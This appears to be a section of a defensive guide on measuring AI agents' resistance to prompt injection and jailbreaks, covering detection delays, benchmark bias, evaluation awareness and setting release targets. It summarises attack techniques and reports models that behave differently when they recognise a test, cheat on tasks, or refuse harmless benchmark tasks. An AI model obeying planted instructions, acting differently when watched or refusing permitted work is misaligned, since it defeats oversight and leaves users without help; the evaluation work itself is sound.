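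The time between false alarms can be censored too, because many harmless recordings end before any false alarm occurs. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate for these recordings as well. Averaging the times from only the recordings that contain a false alarm would make false alarms seem more frequent than they are.

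### Dwell time in real intrusions

The longest record of detection delays outside the laboratory comes from company networks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* gives the latest dwell-time figures, based on the firm's investigations in 2025. The organisation itself first found evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders notified it in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%.

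In ransomware cases, where attackers lock an organisation's data and demand payment, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker 44% of the time. The attacker's message ends the dwell time even though the defenders never detected the attack. A short dwell time can therefore mean either that the defenders detected the attack quickly or that the attacker soon announced it.

The rise in the median dwell time from 11 days to 14 is just as ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities, both of which had a median of 122 days. A larger share of such cases can raise the overall median even if defenders detect each kind of intrusion as fast as before. The median also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, so it could rise if defenders became better at finding old, well-hidden intruders, as the improved detector's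 mean did in the example above.

Sometimes even the start time of an attack is uncertain. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Such an organisation may have deleted the records of the intruder's arrival by the time it discovers the intrusion. It then knows only that the dwell time exceeds the period its logs cover.

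### Why averages rarely show improvement

Even when every incident has a known duration, a year's average is a poor guide to whether a team has become faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič used simulations to examine the average time to fix or contain failures in online services, and concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

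Average incident duration is unreliable mainly because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so one or two long incidents can determine the average. *Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) reports that Davidovič simulated a 10% reduction in every incident's duration and found that the average did not reliably reveal it. The average also often appeared to improve when nothing had changed. Medians and 95th percentiles did little better. According to slides by Nash (2022), the data came from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, but in 2019 the three had only 173, 103 and 609.

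Benninghoff agrees that the ordinary average is misleading but objects to abandoning duration data altogether. He simulated incidents with a median of 70 minutes, of which 5% lasted more than about nine hours. He then compared *geometric means*, which average the logarithms of the durations and so give extreme values less weight. The table shows how often a real improvement was statistically significant:

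| Real reduction in duration | Incidents before and after | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 each | 9% of the time |
| 10% | 1,000 each | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 each | 96% |
| 25% | 100 each | 38% |
| 50% | 100 each | 97% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data to reliably detect a 10% reduction in time-to-detect, but only two years of data to detect a 50% reduction. The ordinary average is even less informative. With 100 incidents on each side of the comparison and the same spread of durations, the average would rise about a third of the time despite a real 10% reduction.

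These simulations model how long failures take to resolve, but delays in detecting attacks are probably just as uneven. Serious attacks are also rarer than service failures, so a company is unlikely to learn from its real incidents whether its detection has become slightly faster.

Staged attacks can provide larger samples. If the email agent's delays varied as widely as Benninghoff's durations, running 500 attacks before a change to the detector and 500 after it would reveal a 20% reduction in the typical delay about four times out of five. This assumes that the detector catches every attack. If it misses some, the company should compare the full curves of attacks detected over time, because a change that catches more of the difficult attacks may again lengthen the average delay.

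## Why can a fixed numeric target mislead?

A company that can measure the email agent's attack success rate will probably want a target for it, such as "under 1%". An insecure agent can meet that target if the attacks are old, the judge is lenient or the suite is small. Even a company that avoids all three mistakes can meet the target without making the agent more secure.

### When the suite becomes the goal

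*Goodhart's law* is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it that way in 1997, but the idea comes from Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. His example was British monetary policy, where an apparently stable link between interest rates and the money supply had recently failed.

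A fixed target for attack success rate can mislead when a developer fixes whatever the test suite finds and then reuses the suite. Suppose a developer runs 500 attacks, trains the agent on the ones that worked and runs the suite again. The rate falls whether the developer has removed an underlying weakness or the agent has only learned to recognise those attacks. The more often the developer repeats this, the less the rate shows about attacks outside the suite.

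*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which training on many more attacks didn't solve the problem. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. They retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

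| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's request is already complete, it tends to reuse it across many tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward varied attacks, but they measure variety only by wording. RL-Hammer met this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, so the variety score was also subject to Goodhart's law.

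The test was small enough that two equally secure agents would differ by this much about one time in ten if the results were independent, although the same pattern appeared in three of the experiment's four setups. The 40 tasks were also known weak spots, so both rates are much higher than they would be on average across ordinary tasks. Because both copies had been through this kind of training, the experiment doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than doing nothing.

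*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same three universities, comes closer to showing that extra attacks can do harm. It argues that generating more attacks doesn't necessarily add coverage, because an attacker rewarded only for success can keep exploiting one way of rewording an injection. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that paper's finding that training on additional attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

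*AutoPI* also measures the trade-off between how often an attack tool succeeds and how many techniques it finds. With 529 attempts each, a version that kept refining a strong known attack broke 67.0% of AgentDojo scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in the researchers' catalogue, while a version that worked through the whole catalogue broke 42.9% using 31. A developer who picked the tool with the higher success rate would test and train against fewer kinds of attack.

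Training can even move a weakness to inputs that the suite doesn't cover. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training to recognise injections in tool results left early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. A suite containing only tool results would have shown only improvement.

The usual remedy is to hide some attacks from the developers. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, and that evaluators report success rates on attack families the developer has not used. The hidden attacks need to differ in technique, because a defence trained narrowly on familiar attacks would also score well against new wordings of them. Each time a developer learns which hidden attacks succeeded and fixes the cause, the hidden set becomes a little more like a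 training set, so someone has to keep replacing it.

### Test attacks and real attacks

An attack success rate is a weighted average over the kinds of attack in the suite:

$$\text{overall rate}=\sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of attacks that belong to kind c, and $r_c$ is the success rate for that kind. The suite's author chooses the weights used in the test, which may differ from the shares among real attacks, since attackers choose those. Suppose 5 of the email agent's 500 test attacks pose as replies in an existing email thread, and the agent obeys all five but none of the others. Its success rate on the suite is 1%. If half of all real attacks posed as such replies, the real rate would be about 50%.

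Kaur measured how much two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur used two methods to score the similarity of texts. One counted the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and the other used a small neural network that represents each text's meaning as numbers.

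| Average similarity | Shared words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary queries, though a set of attacks ought to look different from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark could be far from normal queries and still close to what real attackers send. Checking that would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Given the measured distance, a low rate of harmful answers on these benchmarks does not imply a low rate in everyday use.

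Public contests offer some evidence about what attackers prefer. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) groups prompt injections into six broad mechanisms, based on how their text works on the model. Widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of these. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant, participants favoured the mechanisms that the benchmarks undersample, including text that imitates a trusted source, disguised text and social engineering. Contestants aren't criminals, but they faced a live defence and could choose their own methods.

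Combining benchmarks fills some of the gaps. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes injections along nine dimensions, including the relation between the planted instruction and the user's task. Most of the nine benchmarks it examines cover a small part of the possibilities, and all nine together still leave 13% of the possible pairings of categories untested. The share of real attacks left untested could be higher or lower, since some of those pairings may never occur in practice and others may be common.

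A company can narrow the difference by adding attacks from its own traffic and from the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. But such a collection leaves out attacks that nobody recognised. Attackers also change their methods when a defence starts to work, so weights based on last year's attacks could be badly wrong by the time the company uses them.

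### Averages that hide a severe category

Even if the suite matched real traffic perfectly, an average would give every successful attack the same weight, however harmful. Suppose 475 of the 500 attacks on the email agent have trivial goals, such as adding a joke to a reply, and 25 try to steal confidential data. The agent resists all the trivial attacks and obeys 5 of the serious ones. The overall attack success rate is 1%, even though 20% of the data theft attempts succeed.

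The company could add another 500 trivial attacks and halve the overall rate without fixing the problem. A growing suite may also fill up with trivial attacks unintentionally, because their goals are easier to write and to check automatically.

Averages over techniques can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash against an adaptive attacker. With 150 attempts and a free choice of technique, the attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios. When the testers restricted it to one technique, which imitates the turns of a conversation, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but it probably spread its attempts over too many others.

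The defence that lowers the average attack success rate most may not remove the most vulnerabilities. In the ASPIRE study, which Damianakis and Psounis summarise, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but it removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON.

Setting a separate target for each severe category would address this, but it takes many more tests. If 5 of 25 data-theft attacks succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 41%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 data-theft attacks with no successes, and doing the same for ten categories would take nearly 3,000 attacks.

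Judging a system by its worst category can mistake chance for weakness. If an agent's true attack success rate were 1% in each of ten categories and the company ran 50 attacks in each, at least one category would show a rate of 4% or more about 61% of the time. The company would keep trying to fix weaknesses that were only chance results. It makes more sense to name the few categories where a successful attack could do serious damage before the test, and to run most of the attacks in those.

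### Low attack success from refusing or failing

An agent can meet any target for attack success rate by refusing everything, and less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Zorz notes that agents hardened with standard methods can learn to stop whenever data looks suspicious, which ends both the attack and the user's task. He and colleagues therefore measure three things: the attack success rate, the share of user tasks completed during an attack, and the share completed when there is no attack.

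Inability can look like security too. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which a central agent delegates work to specialised ones. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models, with these results before they added any defence:

| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
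| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fails most ordinary tasks, so it probably fails many of the attacker's tasks too. This probably helps explain why it looks far more secure than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost as secure as Fable 5. Making the model more capable could easily raise its attack success rate without weakening any defence.

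The paper is mainly about CaMeL, a defence that divides an agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program that determines which tools the agent will use. The other model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can't add new actions to the program. The protection can fail when several agents work together. If one agent puts untrusted text into a message to another, the second agent treats the whole message as its user's request. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model doesn't receive.

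Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers also measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

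A target of "under 1%" would lead to poor decisions in two ways. Ordinary CaMeL meets it easily, but every attack that still succeeded used the same gap between agents, and an attacker who knew about that gap could deliberately exploit it. GPT-5.5 meets the target with no defence, which makes CaMeL seem to have drawbacks but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that reading, because GPT-5.5's 0% may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

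A company can pair its security target with a minimum for usefulness. The two don't always conflict. According to Zorz, the Waterloo team's own training method slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks Qwen3-4B completed, from 61.86% to 64.95%, while attackers who kept revising their injections over about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the 40 weak spots. But that gain is only three tasks out of 97. With so few tasks, the margin of error on usefulness is around nine points, so a company could lose a noticeable amount of usefulness without detecting it.

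### Models that recognise a test

Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. These can't be the same runs that produced the 69.1% completion rate above, unless some refused tasks still counted as completed. They suggest the model may associate features of the benchmark with attacks and become cautious even when there is no attack. If so, the benchmark could understate both how often attacks succeed in real use and how useful the model is.

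*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Some models write that they are being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation in which Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations, Apollo and METR, in its written reasoning. Other models may recognise a test without writing about it, so Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity.

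*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour found signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning the judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

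The 43% is not the share of tests with a wrong result. It also doesn't show whether the model's awareness made it behave better or worse, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The audits examine the model's own conduct, not its resistance to attackers, so the figure can't be used to correct an attack success rate.

A model that suspects it is in a security test could behave more or less safely than it would in real use. In a jailbreak test, it might refuse more firmly than it would with a real user, or it might comply because it expects no real harm to follow. With prompt injection, the effect depends on what the model has recognised. An agent that spots the planted instruction is doing what the company wants, and would probably do so in real use as well. But if it recognises the benchmark's fictional bank instead, it may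 be no less vulnerable when working for a real one.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Because it measured cheating rather than attack success, it shows that a cue can change a current model's behaviour, but not that attacks succeed less often in tests.

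An evaluator could run the same comparison with attacks, where half of the runs include a cue that reveals the test. A large difference between the two halves would be a clear warning that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Finding no difference would be ambiguous, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Placing the attacks in copies of real mailboxes would give the email agent fewer clues, but nobody can be certain that it won't notice any.

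### The case for fixed numbers

Despite these faults, a fixed target is usually better than a vague standard such as "acceptably secure". Suppose the company decides in advance that the email agent fails if more than 5 of 500 attacks succeed, and 7 do. Someone will object that two of the successful attacks were unrealistic. They may be right, but nobody looked for unrealistic attacks among the 493 failures, and removing them only from the successes would bias the result. Because the limit was set in advance, people can see when someone is adjusting the result to meet it.

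Kaur recommends *pre-registration*, in which the developer, before deciding whether to release, records the categories of harm, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. Outsiders can then check whether the developer followed the plan. This makes a number easy to audit if the plan also fixes the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, since changing any of these can change the measured rate while the target stays at 1%.

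A fixed limit also forces a decision, because a team that wants to release a failing agent has to argue openly for an exception. Without a limit, a team under pressure to release can call almost any result encouraging, and a cautious team can keep asking for more tests.

Kaur compares safety evaluation with drug testing, where disasters such as thalidomide led to demands for larger trials with plans registered in advance, not for an end to trials. Medical researchers also learned to be careful with stand-ins for the outcome that matters. Lower blood pressure is good evidence for a heart drug only if it predicts fewer heart attacks in the patients who will take it. Similarly, a low attack success rate on a test suite is useful to the extent that it predicts fewer successful attacks on the deployed system.

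The link between meeting a target and resisting real attacks is hardest to establish where the target's faults can't be fully repaired. A company can correct for hidden categories and lost usefulness by adding targets and paying for more tests, and it can slow overfitting to the suite by replacing the held-out attacks. But it can't test against methods that attackers haven't chosen yet, and there is no reliable way yet to establish that a capable model behaves the same when it suspects a test. A larger suite or a stricter target doesn't fix either problem. An agent that meets a target of 0.1% attack success could still fail badly against a new kind of attack.

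## How should a target be set?

A company can derive a target by deciding how much harm it will tolerate, then calculating what the agent and the detector must achieve to stay within that limit. The target still has the faults of any fixed number, but anyone can check the reasoning behind it and revise the target when an assumption proves wrong.

### From tolerable harm to a success rate

The email agent receives 10 hostile messages a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose the company can tolerate an average of one successful attack a year that nobody stops in time, and that the detector and the people responding to it stop 90% of successful attacks before they do lasting harm. The agent can then obey 10 attacks a year, because on average only one of the 10 will get past the detector. The highest tolerable attack success rate is 10 in 3,650, or about 0.27%. In general,

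$$\text{highest tolerable success rate}=\frac{H}{A\,(1-s)}$$

where H is the tolerable number of unstopped successes a year, A is the number of attacks a year and s is the share of successes stopped in time. The rate is per attempt, because A counts hostile messages.

The 500-attack suite is too small to show that the rate is below 0.27%. By the rule of three, that takes about 1,100 independent tests with no successes. Even if all 500 attacks failed, the result would still be consistent with about 22 successes a year, two of them unstopped.

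The company also needs to define "one a year", because an average of one means a 63% chance of at least one unstopped success in any given year. If the directors want a 95% chance of a year with none, the success rate has to be below 0.014%, which takes about 21,000 clean tests to show. It may be cheaper to stop more of the attacks that succeed than to lower the success rate. If the company stopped 99% of them instead of 90%, it could tolerate a success rate of 2.7% and still average one unstopped success a year. Showing that rate takes only 108 clean tests, but showing that 99% of successes are stopped takes another 299 staged attacks, all stopped in time.

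These calculations assume that the attacks in the suite resemble real ones. Kaur notes that without a reason to think so, the test gives no upper bound on the real success rate, even if no attack in the suite succeeds.

The calculations also assume that all kinds of attack are equally likely to be stopped. This is doubtful, because a disguise that fools the agent may fool the detector too. If the detector catches 90% of all hostile messages but only half of those the agent obeys, the company can tolerate just two successes a year. The highest tolerable rate falls to 0.055%, which takes about 5,500 clean tests to show. The company should therefore measure s on successful attacks only. A secure agent provides few of these, so testers may have to stage them with a version of the agent set up to obey the attacker.

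Finally, the company can only estimate how many attacks it receives, since it can't count those that nobody noticed. If the real number is 50 a day instead of 10, the tolerable rate also falls to 0.055%.

### From review capacity to a false positive rate

Suppose the security analyst can review 50 alarms a day. At 95% recall, about 9.5 of them are real, leaving room for about 40 false alarms. The agent reads 99,990 harmless messages a day, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.04%.

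Precision would then be only 19%, but the analyst has time to review the false alarms. A target of 90% precision would force the company to raise the alarm threshold and miss attacks that the analyst could have handled.

A detector that averages 50 alarms a day would exceed 50 on nearly half of all days. To stay within the limit on 19 days out of 20, the average has to be about 40, which lowers the false positive rate to about 0.03%. This assumes that alarms occur independently. If one newsletter sets off 30 alarms at once, the company needs more spare capacity.

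The company can test a detector against this target on its own traffic. If the detector raises at most 29 false alarms on 100,000 independent harmless messages, the company can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.04%.

The targets also have to be achievable together. At the invented threshold settings given earlier, the detector caught 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1% and 50% with a rate of 0.005%. At 0.04%, it would catch between 50% and 80%, so it probably can't stop 90% of successful attacks. If it stopped 70%, the tolerable attack success rate would fall from 0.27% to 0.09%. The company would then need more analysts, a better detector or a more resistant agent. It could also have employees approve replies to messages with lower suspicion scores, which would keep those alarms out of the analyst's queue.

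### From the speed of harm to a time limit

The time limit depends on how quickly harm becomes irreversible. In the invented incident described earlier, the agent forwarded a file one minute after opening the hostile message, and the attacker used a password from the file 11 minutes later. The company could have changed the password during those 11 minutes, but it couldn't have taken back the file.

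A company can give itself more time by delaying irreversible actions. If the email system holds messages to unfamiliar addresses for 10 minutes, an analyst can cancel them during that time. If the analyst needs six minutes to respond to an alarm, the alarm must come within four minutes of the start of the hold.

The target should be a share of all successful attacks, such as "the company cancels the outgoing message within 10 minutes in at least 90% of successful attacks". This target counts missed attacks as failures, whereas a target for mean time-to-detect would leave them out. The 90% is s in the formula above, so a slower response lowers the attack success rate that the company can tolerate.

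To show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 90% of attacks in time, the company must stage 29 attacks and stop all of them in time, or stage 46 and miss only one. If it also shows with 95% confidence that it meets the target for attack success, it can be at least 90% confident that it meets both targets.

### Testing against the upper bound

The company should compare the target with the upper confidence bound, not the measured rate. If 1 of 500 attacks succeeds, the measured rate of 0.2% is below the target of 0.27%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%. If the company used the measured rate, an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, nearly twice the target, would have a 29% chance of passing a 500-attack test. Using the upper bound also removes the incentive to keep the test suite small.

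Good agents often fail when no successful attacks are allowed. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.1% has only a 34% chance of passing 1,092 tests. If the company instead plans 2,830 tests and allows up to three successful attacks, the same agent has a 69% chance of passing. The limit is just as strict, because three successful attacks in 2,830 tests also give an upper bound of about 0.27%.

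Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for published results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests.

### Separate targets by severity

Attacks that do very different amounts of harm need different targets. The table divides the 3,650 attacks a year into three invented categories and assumes that the company stops 90% of successes in each.

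| Attacker's goal | Attacks a year | Tolerable unstopped successes | Highest success rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal confidential messages | 730 | 1 in 10 years | 0.14% | 2,186 |
| Send fraudulent messages to customers | 920 | 1 a year | 1.1% | 275 |
| Add jokes or advertising to replies | 2,000 | 20 a year | 10% | 29 |

Almost nine-tenths of the tests cover the most serious category, although it accounts for only a fifth of the attacks. A suite that matched the mix of real attacks would mostly cover jokes and advertising.

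### When to review the target

A target goes out of date when the facts behind it change. If hostile messages rise from 10 to 40 a day, an agent that just meets the 0.27% target will have four unstopped attacks a year instead of one. The company should therefore set a review date and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new tool for the agent or a serious incident.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes a similar approach. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, and it covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think one is no longer adequate. For each model, they must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting its risks would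 no longer hold. For the email agent, one condition could be "more than 20 hostile messages a day for a month".

### How much evidence a release needs

The 95% confidence level used so far is a convention that ignores how serious a mistake would be. Kaur derives the required evidence from two quantities. The *loss ratio* L is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. The *prior odds* O₀ are the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe.

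Releasing makes sense if its expected cost is no higher than that of delay, which is true when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. A clean test multiplies the prior odds by the factor Λ₀ introduced earlier, so the test is strong enough when

$$\Lambda_0\le\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Suppose releasing an unsafe email agent would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and that the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, testing must cut the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an attack success rate of 0.27% is unsafe and half that is acceptable, this takes 3,355 tests without a successful attack, about three times as many as the 95% bound required. With the other assumptions unchanged, Kaur calculates that an unsafe rate of 1% would need 915 such tests and a rate of 0.01% would need 92,097.

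The rule can also justify less testing. If results from earlier versions had reduced the odds to 1 in 10, the email agent would need only half as many tests. When a mistake would have minor consequences and the system is probably acceptable, the rule may require no further tests.

Its main weakness is that both inputs, the loss ratio and the prior odds, are judgements. A team in a hurry can reduce the testing required by claiming to be confident in its system. The company may also underestimate the loss ratio, because delays hurt the company itself while customers suffer much of the harm from a leak. Kaur recommends publishing both inputs with the result, which at least lets others challenge them. It would also help if someone outside the release team chose them before the test.

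### Four approaches to setting a target

#### An absolute ceiling

The 0.27% limit is an absolute ceiling. It doesn't depend on how other systems perform, so it doesn't loosen if the whole industry gets worse, and it is easy to check. But it is only as sound as the reasoning used to derive it, and it can become meaningless if someone changes the attacks or the judge.

xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, set a ceiling of this kind in its safety framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before the company would deploy it. The framework doesn't explain why 5% would be acceptable. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. It also didn't mention repeated attempts. If a model answers 5% of questions on the first attempt,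 a user who rewords each one 14 times could get answers to as many as 54%.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests a different unit for a ceiling. The research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost can show when a low success rate offers little protection. At a success rate of 0.27% per message, an attacker needs about 365 messages on average for each success. If each message costs 10 cents, the total is less than $40, which wouldn't deter someone seeking a valuable file, though the risk of detection over so many messages might.

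#### No worse than the last version

A company can instead require that each new version be no easier to attack than the one before. It doesn't have to agree first on how much harm is tolerable, and it can test both versions against the same attacks, which makes the comparison more precise. This approach suits routine updates to a system that is already secure enough.

But if the last version was insecure, the new one can be equally insecure and still pass. Small declines in security can also add up, because no test can show that two rates are exactly equal and the company has to allow some margin. If each version may have an attack success rate up to 20% higher than the last, the rate could be about six times as high after 10 releases. Comparing every release with the same approved version prevents this drift. The company should also lower the limit when the agent gains new powers, because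 the same success rate does more harm once the agent can make payments.

#### Relative to a reference system

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the benchmark's grades are relative to a reference system. A system is graded "Very Good" if it gives at most half as many unsafe responses as the reference, "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it gives 1.5 to 3 times as many and "Poor" if it gives at least 3 times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe responses.

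A reference helps correct for the test's difficulty, because harder attacks raise the rates of both systems. It can also reduce the effect of judge errors but not eliminate it. The benchmark's judge wrongly marked 29.7% of acceptable responses as unsafe in a check that included jailbreaks. If that rate held throughout the test, a perfect system would appear to give unsafe responses about 30% of the time and could never be graded "Excellent". If the reference system had a measured rate of 40%, the average for the 39 text-only systems tested, the perfect system would be graded only "Good". This may partly explain why none of the 39 was graded above "Good" under attack. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than they would accept in version 1.0. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

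A relative grade also doesn't show that a system is safe enough. A grade of "Good" means the system is competitive with current general-purpose chatbots, which may all be easy to jailbreak. Goel and colleagues say the grades are not a risk assessment, because an attacker may need only one success.

One recommendation is for organisations to set their own limit before release on the *resilience gap*, the fall in the share of acceptable responses when jailbreaks are added. This limit can favour systems that were already unsafe without jailbreaks. Across 39 tested systems, the share of acceptable responses to prompts about sexual content fell from 59% to 53%, a gap of about 6 points. For hate, it fell from 89% to 63%, a gap of about 26 points. A 10-point limit would pass sexual content and fail hate, even though the share of acceptable responses under attack was higher for hate. A limit on the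 gap therefore also needs a minimum share of acceptable responses under attack.

The European Commission's chapter also lets developers compare a new model with a reference model, which must have already passed a full assessment or been on sale before the chapter appeared. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip some requirements, such as independent external evaluation. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences from the reference model, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements. The comparison doesn't require any particular attack success rate.

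#### A required procedure with no number

Most official guidance specifies how to assess a system but not what result it must achieve. The same chapter requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, justify their criteria for accepting risk, and add a safety margin to account for attackers getting around the safeguards. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and developers must test this where their case for release depends on the safeguards. The chapter sets no numeric attack success rate.

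NIST's guidance concentrates on measurement. Its voluntary draft on automated benchmarks has three main sections, which cover choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. A separate NIST report describes statistical models for estimating that uncertainty more precisely. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, sets out a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's own objectives, much as the email agent's targets start from tolerable harm. None of this guidance gives an attack success rate that a system must meet.

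Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, could not provide a target because its scope excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

Developers can also drop numerical limits from their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 developers, including xAI. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June no longer contains the limit of 1 in 20. It refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", with a full assessment at least once a year.

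A required procedure can allow for new attacks, doubtful test results and differences between products, which a single number can't. It also makes sense when nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to justify a numerical limit. But two companies can follow the same procedure and accept very different risks, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether "sufficiently robust" means 0.1% or 10%. The European Commission's chapter partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to send their justification to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. xAI's old limit was poorly defined, but readers could at least ask whether a model had met it.

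The email agent's company can combine these approaches. An absolute ceiling makes sense for the theft of confidential messages, where the company can estimate the harm and run enough tests. For routine updates, it can also compare each new version with a fixed, approved one. A numeric limit is harder to set for adaptive attacks, because the true success rate could still be 14% even if 20 campaigns all fail. The company could instead require a set number of campaigns before each major release and have someone outside the development team decide whether the results are acceptable.

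## How do the metrics work as gates in continuous integration?

A *gate* is an automatic check in a software pipeline that blocks a change when a stated condition fails. The email agent's company could use one to block any new version of the agent that obeys too many test attacks. Gates often run with nobody watching, so the company has to decide in advance how to handle chance variation, broken tests and results near the limit.

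### From a change to a decision

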